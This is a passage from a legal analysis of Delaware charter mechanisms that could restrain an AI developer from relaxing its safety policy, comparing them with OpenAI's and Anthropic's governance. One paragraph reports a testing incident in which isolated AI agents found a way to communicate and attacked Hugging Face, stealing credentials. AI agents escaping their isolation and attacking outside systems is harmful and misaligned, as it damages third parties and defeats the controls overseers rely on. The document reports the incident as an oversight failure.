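The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence that the veto is valid, because hardly anyone has both the standing and a reason to sue. U.S. Steel has no public stockholders like the pension fund that challenged Moelis's agreement. Its parent, Nippon, accepted the veto to complete the purchase. If Nippon asked the Court of Chancery to strike the veto down, it would risk breaching the national security agreement and the condition on which Trump allowed the deal.

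Having a single parent company also removes most of the conflict over fiduciary duties. When the government keeps an unprofitable plant open, the cost falls on Nippon, which knew the terms when it bought the company. If an AI developer had thousands of stockholders, some would have voted against the clause or never read it, and some of them would sue if a veto cost them money.

Federal law could also make the Delaware question irrelevant. The government can enforce the national security agreement whether or not the charter is valid, so a judge might order U.S. Steel to keep a plant open without considering section 102(b)(1). A private safety institute has no such agreement. If a court struck down the Class S veto as contrary to Delaware law, a backup contract under section 122(18) would probably fail for the same reason.

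The sample clause has one advantage in this comparison, its narrower scope. U.S. Steel needs consent for decisions about prices, pay, plants, suppliers and investment, while the developer would need it only for one kind of change to one policy. A lawyer giving an opinion on the sample clause could cite U.S. Steel as a working example of a much broader veto, but would have to base the opinion on the statute and the Delaware Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moelis*.

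## Other charter terms that could restrain the same decision

If a developer does not trust any outsider with a veto, or cannot find a Class S holder that its investors accept, its charter can still restrain the same decision. The charter can deny the company the power to release certain models, require a particular director's approval, or require almost the whole board to agree.

### A limit on the company's purposes or powers

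Every Delaware charter states the company's purposes. Section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code lets a company claim all lawful activities in one sentence, "except for express limitations, if any", and section 102(b)(1) allows limits on its powers. A developer could use both:

> The purpose of the Corporation is to engage in any lawful activity, except that it has no power to release a model unless outside testers have reported that they tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards against helping with a biological weapon.

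The testers' report can serve as the trigger because section 102(d) lets a charter's purposes depend on outside facts, though it doesn't allow this for some other parts of the charter, such as the company's name.

This limit takes the decision away from the board, while the sample clause only adds a condition to it. *Jones Apparel* upheld a restriction that took a decision away from the board. The words "express limitations" also give the drafter more specific permission for this limit than for the sample clause.

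It is safer to write the release rule itself into the charter, as above, than to refer to the company's release policy. A clause denying the company power to release a model "that its release policy bars" would make the company follow whatever policy it has, which the sample clause does not do, but the board could still relax the policy by rewriting it. Naming today's version of the policy would fix the rules in place, but would invite the objection in *Seavitt* to importing a private document into a charter.

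Under section 124, in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, a release that the charter forbids would not be automatically invalid, but a stockholder could sue to stop it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to forbid the unauthorised business or dissolve the company. The company, or stockholders acting on its behalf, can sue the directors and officers responsible for any loss. Employees, customers and safety institutes cannot use the section unless they own stock, but it sets no minimum holding, so an institute could buy one share of a listed developer and sue. Enforcement therefore doesn't depend on a single holder, who might run out of money or lose interest.

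A stockholder who sues late may get very little. If the release is part of a contract, the court can set the contract aside only if every party to it is before the court and the result would be equitable. The court may award those parties compensation for their losses, but not for profits they expected to make. Setting the contract aside could work if the developer had licensed the model to one cloud company, but is very unlikely to if it had a million subscribers. Suing the directors for damages is no better, because a forbidden release may be profitable and leave the company with no loss.

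The board and the stockholders can remove the limit by amending the charter, since section 242 of the Delaware Code lets a company change its "corporate powers and purposes". A founder with most of the votes could supply the stockholders' approval alone. The charter could instead require approval from 80% of the stock, and under section 242(b)(4), repealing that requirement would also take 80%.

A higher threshold makes the rule harder to correct as well as harder to abandon. If a model on sale needed an urgent fix that the testers hadn't yet examined, a Class S holder could consent within the hour. Under the flat limit, the company would need a charter amendment, and a listed company would have to call a stockholder meeting first. The flat limit therefore suits a short rule that the developer is confident it will never regret, which does not describe most of a release policy.

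### A director with a special vote

Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code allows a charter to give one share class the right to elect a director with more or less voting power than other directors. The Delaware General Assembly added this permission in 1974 through *Chapter 437*. The current text also allows a charter to give special voting powers to a director elected by all the stockholders.

Extra votes are a clumsy way to create a veto. Suppose a board has seven directors and the one elected by Class S has six votes on safety matters. The other six directors have six of the twelve votes, one short of a majority, so they can't relax the policy alone. But if one of them misses the meeting, the Class S director has six of the eleven votes and can pass any safety measure alone, including one that relaxes the policy. Section 141(d) also changes the statute's references to a majority of directors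 to mean a majority of votes. Read literally, that could leave the other six unable to form a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting.

Requiring the director's approval avoids this arithmetic:

> The holder of the Class S share may elect one director. Only the full board may change the release policy, and any change that would allow the release of a model the existing policy bars requires that director's vote in favour.

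The words "only the full board" keep management from making the change and the board from delegating it to a committee without the Class S director.

Charters often require the venture investors' director to approve special dividends or the issue of debt securities, according to the law firm Mintz (2019). Mintz argues that such a requirement gives directors unequal voting power, even if each has one vote, because one director has a veto that the others lack.

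The approval has to be in the charter because of *Sinchareonkul*. According to Potter Anderson's *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, the court found a colorable claim, meaning one with enough substance to go forward, that bylaws giving a chairman a tie-breaking vote were invalid. The ruling was only preliminary, but it agreed with an earlier decision about a takeover defence.

In June 1997, the board of Toll Brothers adopted a rights plan. If a bidder bought 15% of the stock, every other stockholder could buy new shares at half price, which would make a hostile takeover ruinously expensive. Boards can normally cancel such a plan, but until June 2007 only the directors who were in office when this one was adopted, or successors they approved, could cancel it. Even if a bidder had persuaded the stockholders to replace the whole board, the new directors could not have cancelled the plan.

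The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a stockholder's challenge in 1998. The opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc*, held that unequal powers among directors must appear in the charter and that the board cannot create them by itself. The company compared its favoured directors to a board committee, which needs no charter term. The court answered that any later board can abolish a committee, whereas no later board could have ended this arrangement before 2007. (The opinion also limited unequal powers to companies with classified boards, a condition that today's section 141(d) does not contain.)

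Under *Carmody*, an AI developer's directors could not resolve that only they, or successors they chose, may ever relax the release policy. They could give the decision to a safety committee, but the next board could dissolve the committee.

*Lehrman v. Cohen* answers the objection that one director's veto unlawfully takes decisions away from the others. The company was Giant Food, and the tie-breaking share had a par value of $10 and no right to dividends. Jacob Lehrman argued that the arrangement made the other directors delegate their duties to an arbitrator. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that the stockholders had conferred the fifth director's powers through the charter, as section 141(a) allows. It also held that a class of stock may have voting rights without any other rights, and that having only one share in the class made no legal difference. These last two holdings also support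 the Class S share. An opponent could distinguish the case because Giant Food's voting stockholders had approved the arrangement unanimously, but section 141(a) does not require unanimity.

The history of the case suggests that whoever holds the deciding vote may be tempted to trade it for personal benefit. The share went to Joseph Danzansky, the company's lawyer, who elected himself to the board in 1950 and had no tie to break for fourteen years. In October 1964, he voted his share in favour of giving himself a fifteen-year employment contract at $67,600 a year, and the board elected him president by three votes to two. Lehrman also claimed that this breached fiduciary duties, but the appeal did not cover that claim. A developer's charter could reduce the temptation by barring the Class S director from taking a job with the company for several years after leaving the board.

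The Class S director owes fiduciary duties in every vote, while the holder of the share probably owes none when it refuses consent. In an ordinary corporation, a director who concludes that releasing the model would serve the company's long-term value must approve the change, even if the safety institute objects. The institute cannot dictate the director's vote, but it can choose someone whose judgement it trusts. Under section 141(k), only the institute can remove that director without cause, so it may soon replace a director who disappoints it.

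The charter also needs to say what happens when the seat is empty. Section 223, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets the remaining directors whom a class elected fill that class's vacancies. If the class elects only one director, no such director remains, and the seat stays empty until the institute acts. Under the wording above, the board could not relax the policy in the meantime. Adding "while that seat is filled" would solve this problem, but it would also let the board relax the policy on the day the director resigned.

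### A supermajority of the board

By default, relaxing a policy takes surprisingly few votes. Under section 141(b), a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can act for the board. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can relax the release policy. The section lets the charter or the bylaws require more votes, and section 102(b)(4) confirms this for charters. The developer could write:

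> The board shall have seven directors. Only the full board may change the release policy, and a change that allows the release of a model the policy previously barred requires the votes of six directors.

Requiring six director votes avoids the dispute over whether the sample clause requires a "larger" vote, since the DGCL already sets a default for board votes and six is larger. The requirement is also easy to defend as a rule of procedure. In *Wagner*, a company's founder had agreed to consent to an action if all eight independent directors supported it. The judge treated the unanimity requirement as procedural, even though any one of the eight could block the action. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed and remanded *Wagner* in May 2026, after *Moelis* had changed the law on void acts.

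The first sentence of the clause fixes the size of the board so that a majority can't enlarge it to get the sixth vote. Suppose five directors want to relax the policy and two refuse. If the bylaws let the board set its own size, the five could add a seat and, under section 223, fill it with an ally. Replacing "six directors" with "six-sevenths of the directors" would only delay the five, who could add seven allies and win by twelve votes to two. When the charter fixes the number of directors, section 141(b) requires a charter amendment to change it. Under section 242(b)(4), six directors would have to support any amendment that repealed the voting rule itself.

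Holders of a majority of the shares can still remove the two dissenting directors without giving a reason and elect replacements, unless the board is classified or the company has cumulative voting (a system that helps minority stockholders elect directors). A supermajority rule also has no effect when the directors agree. In the dispute between the developer and the safety institute described earlier, all seven directors voted to relax the policy, so even a rule requiring unanimity would not have blocked the change.

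### Comparison with the sample clause

| Charter term | Who decides whether to relax the policy | Duties that bind them | How quickly the policy can change | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat limit on powers | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Fiduciary duties for directors; generally none for stockholders | Usually weeks or longer in a listed company; faster if a few holders have the votes | The statute expressly allows limits; a safety rule of this kind is untested |
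| Approval by the Class S director | The board, including that director | Fiduciary duties for everyone voting | Within a day | Express permission in section 141(d), and common in venture charters |
| Six of seven directors | The board | Fiduciary duties for everyone voting | Within a day | Express permission in sections 141(b) and 102(b)(4); the least open to doubt |
| Sample clause | The board and the Class S holder | Fiduciary duties for directors; probably none for the holder | Within a day if the holder agrees | Strong support in *Moelis*, but no decision on such a clause |

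The terms with the clearest legal basis leave the decision to directors, who must weigh the safety risk against the company's interests. This reassures investors but is a weakness if the purpose is to protect the public from a risk the company would profit from taking.

Pressure from competitors also affects the four terms differently. A competitor's release could quickly persuade six directors, and the Class S director might conclude in good faith that the company will fail unless it follows. The institute has no stake in the company's survival and can refuse. Under the flat limit, the board would have to explain publicly to its stockholders why it wants permission to release a model that failed its tests, or one that nobody outside the company has tested.

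A developer can combine these terms. For example, the charter could ban the most dangerous releases and apply the sample clause to the rest of the policy. If the institute already has a veto, also giving it a director whose approval is required would add little restraint, since both let it block the same change. An ordinary board seat, like the government's at U.S. Steel, would be more useful, because the director could ask about a failed test before anyone proposed to change the policy.

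## What OpenAI and Anthropic adopted

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and each has a share class whose holder is supposed to protect the company's mission. Both holders can choose directors, but neither seems to have a charter veto over the company's safety policy. OpenAI agreed by contract to give a safety committee power over releases. Anthropic's charter entitles a trust to advance notice of some decisions but gives it no right to block them.

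### The approvals attached to OpenAI's Class N stock

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Its business later moved into a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, and in 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed course after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and proposed a PBC that the nonprofit would still oversee. (Delaware's financial adviser for the review was Moelis & Company, the bank in the *Moelis* case.)

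OpenAI set out its commitments to California in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*, dated October 27, 2025. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit holds the PBC's Class N common stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's prior written approval for six kinds of action.

| What needs the nonprofit's approval | Kind of decision |
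|---|---|
| Amending the company's Corporate Governance Guidelines | Internal policy |
| Amending Article III of the charter, which states the mission | Structural |
| Selling material assets, or a "Deemed Liquidation Event" (usually a merger or sale of the company) | Structural |
| Issuing more Class N stock | Structural |
| Creating or issuing other stock that can vote on directors, with exceptions for Class B stock | Structural |
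| Amending the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Structural |

Five of the six are structural, and venture charters routinely contain similar terms. The last one covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", much like the wording in *Avatex*. But it applies only if the change hurts the Class N holder "disproportionately", so an amendment that weakened every class equally might not need the nonprofit's approval.

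The nonprofit's right to approve changes to the governance guidelines is the closest of the six to the sample clause. A board can normally rewrite such guidelines by itself, but here a stockholder must agree first. This right may not be in the charter. The memorandum quotes the charter's wording for the other five items but gives only the guidelines' title for this one and leaves the details to "definitive documents". Such guidelines usually cover subjects like directors' independence and board committees, not the tests a model must pass. But if OpenAI moved the core rules of its release policy into the guidelines, the nonprofit's existing approval right would cover them.

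### Directors who may consider only the mission

OpenAI's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". For these issues, the clause replaces the balancing that section 365 requires of a PBC's directors.

In the memorandum, the parties describe the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)", presumably meaning that section's exception for charter terms on how the corporation manages its business. An opponent could reply that section 365's balancing is mandatory, and could cite Laster's view in *Rich* that a charter needs express authority to change fiduciary duties. OpenAI's best answer is that section 141(a) provides that authority. It could also point out that Delaware's Attorney General demanded the clause, which is some evidence of its validity but does not bind a court. The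 sample clause is more modest in this respect because it leaves the directors' duties unchanged.

If OpenAI's directors faced the developer's earlier dispute with the safety institute, the clause would bar them from considering the sales they were losing to the rival. They could still approve the release if they concluded that the model's benefits to the public outweighed the risk, or that humanity would be safer if a careful company stayed ahead of a careless one. The clause would also be hard to enforce, since directors who wanted the revenue could usually find a reason connected with the mission.

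The nonprofit's ability to block the clause's removal depends partly on which article contains the clause. Changes to Article III require the nonprofit's approval, but that requirement might not cover a clause in another article. The nonprofit would still have some protection, because it appoints the board, and the board must propose any charter amendment.

### The safety committee's contract

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is much closer to the institute that holds the Class S share. It is a committee of the nonprofit's board, not the company's, and the nonprofit's directors defined its authority in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Class S holder could not halt a release that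 the company's own thresholds allowed.

The committee sits outside the company, so it needs a way to bind the company to its decisions. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised that the company and the nonprofit would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI thus put its structural consent rights in the charter and the main operational one in a separate agreement, much as venture investors do. Section 122(18) authorises such contracts.

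The contract's terms are not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy groups, wrote in September that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the approval right, "including whether it remains in place". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the contract defines safety and security, whether rewriting the release policy needs approval, or whether the right would survive a public offering, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. Critics of section 122(18) had warned about this loss of public disclosure. The charter is public, and OpenAI had not amended it since the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain.

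The company and the nonprofit could presumably amend the contract by agreement. In September 2026 their boards had the same members, except that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board. If the other directors wanted to weaken the approval right, they would be on both sides of the negotiation. The mission-only clause reduces this concern because it covers the committee's members as well as the company's board, so a director who serves on both has the same duty in each role on safety questions.

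The California Attorney General provides the outside check. OpenAI must promptly give him the contract and any material amendment to it. It must also give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice. For a change of control, a change to the mission or a reduction in the Class N rights, the nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' notice before it consents. He has no veto over any of these, but he would have time to go to court.

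Kolter has better access to information than the sample clause would give the safety institute. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the same information on safety and security as its directors.

In May 2026, Kolter described how the committee had used its power when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Kolter said that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that a body outside the company's board can slow a release without a lawsuit, as the government did with the halt at Granite City. It is weaker evidence that the committee could enforce its contractual right, because the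 company did not resist the requests. The quoted testimony also does not identify the models or show whether the company would have delayed them anyway.

### Critics of OpenAI's arrangement

Not For Private Gain's main example of weak oversight is a security failure that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole some of its internal credentials. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

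The lawyers argue that these were the decisions the mission-only clause and the committee were meant to govern. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI had also not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, which the memorandum required it to do by late October 2026.

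Much of this criticism relies on the committee's public silence, and the committee could have been active without publishing anything. But the incident does show a limit of vetoes over releases. OpenAI had not released the models, so the sample clause would not have applied. The committee also has authority over model development, but that authority would have helped only if employees had reported the problem in time to stop the tests.

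A second complaint concerns OpenAI's release policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which by September had not changed since April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older policy. The *Preparedness Framework* provides for work with outside testers, whereas under the new document OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one applies mostly to models it deploys externally. OpenAI arguably has more reason to follow the newer, weaker framework, because breaking it can lead to penalties under California's AI safety law.

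The sample clause fits this case awkwardly. It applies when the company changes "its release policy", but OpenAI left the old text unchanged and added a second document. A Class S holder would have to argue that the two documents together made up the policy and that the addition relaxed it. A drafter could prevent this dispute by extending the veto to any document on the same subject and providing that the stricter rule applies until the holder consents.

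The lawyers also complain that OpenAI acted too slowly to strengthen the policy. A veto over relaxing the policy could not have forced the company to strengthen it. The *Preparedness Framework* sets no safeguards for models that reach its highest, "critical" level of capability, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model got there. The company then classified its Astra model as critical in hacking ability before making the update. In August it promised new safeguards and a revised framework, and took steps to slow training in the meantime.

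### Anthropic's Class T stock

Anthropic's share class gives its holder more influence over board membership than over board decisions. The company created Class T stock in 2023 for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no equity in Anthropic. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust elected four.

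The stock also has what Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls "protective provisions". These require only that the Trust receive notice of certain actions, whereas those in a venture charter require consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, which describes the charter as amended in September 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares as examples of actions that require notice.

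Neither example is a change to safety policy, and the first might not cover an ordinary release. When Anthropic sells access to a model, the model stays on computers that the company controls or rents, so it is doubtful that this counts as a transfer. Giving another company the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is more likely to count. Anthropic's provision may therefore cover a deal like the licence to an independent company, which the sample clause does not cover.

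Notice is useful if the Trust can act on it. The trustees could urge the directors they elected to vote against a transfer, or replace directors who supported it. loops presumes this is the purpose of the provisions. But the trustees would have to act before the transaction closes, whereas a holder with a consent right can block it by doing nothing.

As of October 7, 2026, the Trust also lacked a majority of the sitting directors, although it could fill four of the board's seven seats. One of those four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders. Under the September charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. The board could therefore have relaxed the safety policy over the objections of all three directors the Trust had elected. The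 trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter did contain a consent requirement that could cover operational matters, but it belonged to investors. According to loops, matters listed in a private agreement needed the approval of either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, one more than the number of directors the Trust elects. Because the list was outside the charter, the requirement would have been open to the objection in *Seavitt*. The September version omits it, though the investors' private agreement may still give their director some powers.

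### Who can change the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's release policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, began with version 1.0 in September 2023 and reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The board's practice has been to approve changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees can object, but the board may still go ahead. If a later version gave the trustees a vote, that vote would come from the policy rather than the charter and would last only as long as the policy did.

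Anthropic substantially relaxed its AI safety policy in February 2026. It had pledged to stop training a model that passed a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. One executive argued that "unilateral commitments" made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote about not tying the company "to the mast".

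A charter veto is meant for decisions like this one, in which a company gives up a strict rule under competitive pressure. But the Class S holder might not have been able to stop it, because the sample clause covers rules about releasing models and the pledge was about training them. To protect such a pledge, a drafter would have to extend the veto to rules on development. Investors would find that harder to accept, since it could stop the company from building its next product rather than just delay the sale of a finished one.

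The new policy gave the Trust a consent right in one situation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Trust must approve a decision to proceed with development and deployment if it rests partly on "marginal" risk, which is the danger a model adds to what already exists, including competitors' models. The developer's directors in the earlier dispute reasoned this way when they noted that a rival already sold a similar model. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have needed the trustees' approval to proceed on that basis.

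This is the closest Anthropic has come to the sample clause, but the right is in the policy it is supposed to protect. The board could remove the right by amending the policy, and the charter does not appear to require the Trust's consent. Anthropic may already have changed the right. The contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) list "governance and review changes" among the policy's recent revisions.

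### The 2026 offering documents

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and began presenting the offering to investors on November 10. If the offering closes on the proposed terms, the company will have five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the co-founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
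| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on matters put to stockholders generally | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

(Anthropic's Class N has nothing in common with OpenAI's except the letter.)

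Classes F and T each consist of a single share, and they confirm that a leading AI developer is willing to give a special power to one share with no economic value. The Class S share takes the same form. But neither Class F nor Class T has a veto over safety policy. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class T "does not otherwise have voting rights" on matters submitted to stockholders generally. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy.

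The filing describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members. A vacancy doesn't change the number of authorized members, so if Class T seats are empty, the Class T directors actually serving could be a minority of the board.

The founders' position is strong because their Class F share controls the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and new stock cannot dilute its 50.1%. The share disappears only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), whereas Class T has no expiry date.

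People have disagreed since 2023 about whether others can take away the Trust's power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the Trust might have little real power, because large enough majorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' agreement. The lawyers who described the arrangement had defended this as a "failsafe" that protected stockholders against the trustees. loops found no such override in the September 2026 charter, which allows Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only if the Trust agrees. The writer suspects that the override is now in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

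The proposed structure seems to keep some version of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' Class E stock carries a vote only on limited matters, presumably including this one. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is weaker than a Class S holder with a separate class vote.

To explain these choices, Anthropic says that it created the Trust to help balance its goals as a PBC, and that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the filing's aim of preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if someone outside the Trust obtained the Class T share.

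Mowshowitz replies that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The list of trustees partly supports this. In October they were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has named "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" as the standard for trustees. Those qualities suit people who choose directors, but a holder who had to decide whether a particular test could safely be dropped would also need technical staff, as would the institute with the Class S share.

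### Comparison with the sample clause

| Arrangement | Who could stop a relaxation | Legal instrument | Who could remove that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample clause | The Class S holder, by refusing consent | Charter | The board and stockholders, but only with the holder's separate vote if the veto is a right of the share |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The committee, if the contract treats a relaxation as a safety action | Contract | Presumably the company and the nonprofit by agreement, with notice to the state |
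| OpenAI's Class N stock | The nonprofit, by replacing directors | Charter | Nobody without the nonprofit's approval |
| Anthropic's Class T stock | The directors the Trust elects, if they have the votes | Charter | Reportedly the founders and employees together, under the proposed structure |
| Anthropic's rule on marginal risk | The Trust, for decisions that rest on marginal risk | Release policy, version 3.0 | The board, by amending the policy |

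OpenAI's committee has the broadest power in practice, since it can stop a release that the policy allows. However, the instrument that grants this power is less durable than a charter term, and the people who would have to enforce it against the company are largely its own directors. Anthropic's Trust has a firmer place in the charter, but it can influence a decision to relax the safety policy only through other people's votes. The directors it elects may vote for a change that the trustees oppose.

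Replacing directors is also a slow way to stop a release. The trustees would have to hear of the proposal, find a candidate and replace a director before the board acted. A veto does not depend on the trustees acting first, provided the company obeys it.

### Why neither company chose a charter veto

Neither company seems to have explained why it did not give its special share class a veto over safety policy. Doubt about whether Delaware law allows such a veto is not a convincing explanation. By the time OpenAI restructured, Laster had already written in *Moelis* that a single golden share in the charter could carry approval rights like those the founder held by contract. A lawyer worried about validity would have preferred the charter to a contract.

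The designers may have thought a veto unnecessary. A body that appoints most or all of the directors can influence every decision, including ones that no drafter foresaw, and is less likely than a veto holder to cause a stalemate. This explanation is less likely for OpenAI, because its nonprofit already appointed the whole board and the parties still thought that safety decisions needed the committee's separate approval.

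Flexibility is a better explanation for Anthropic. Its policy went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in under three years, and many revisions of that kind tighten one rule while loosening another. Under the sample clause, each revision could have led to an argument over whether it relaxed the policy. The reasons executives gave for dropping the pledge to pause also suggest they did not want anyone to be able to hold the company to a rule its competitors ignored. A veto would give its holder that power, which is why someone who distrusts the company's future judgement would want one.

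For OpenAI, the contract may have been the easiest way to preserve what already existed. The committee predated the restructuring, and the memorandum describes its approval right as "consistent with current practice". With a contract, the parties could continue that practice without defining safety and security in a public charter, where correcting the definition later would have required an amendment.
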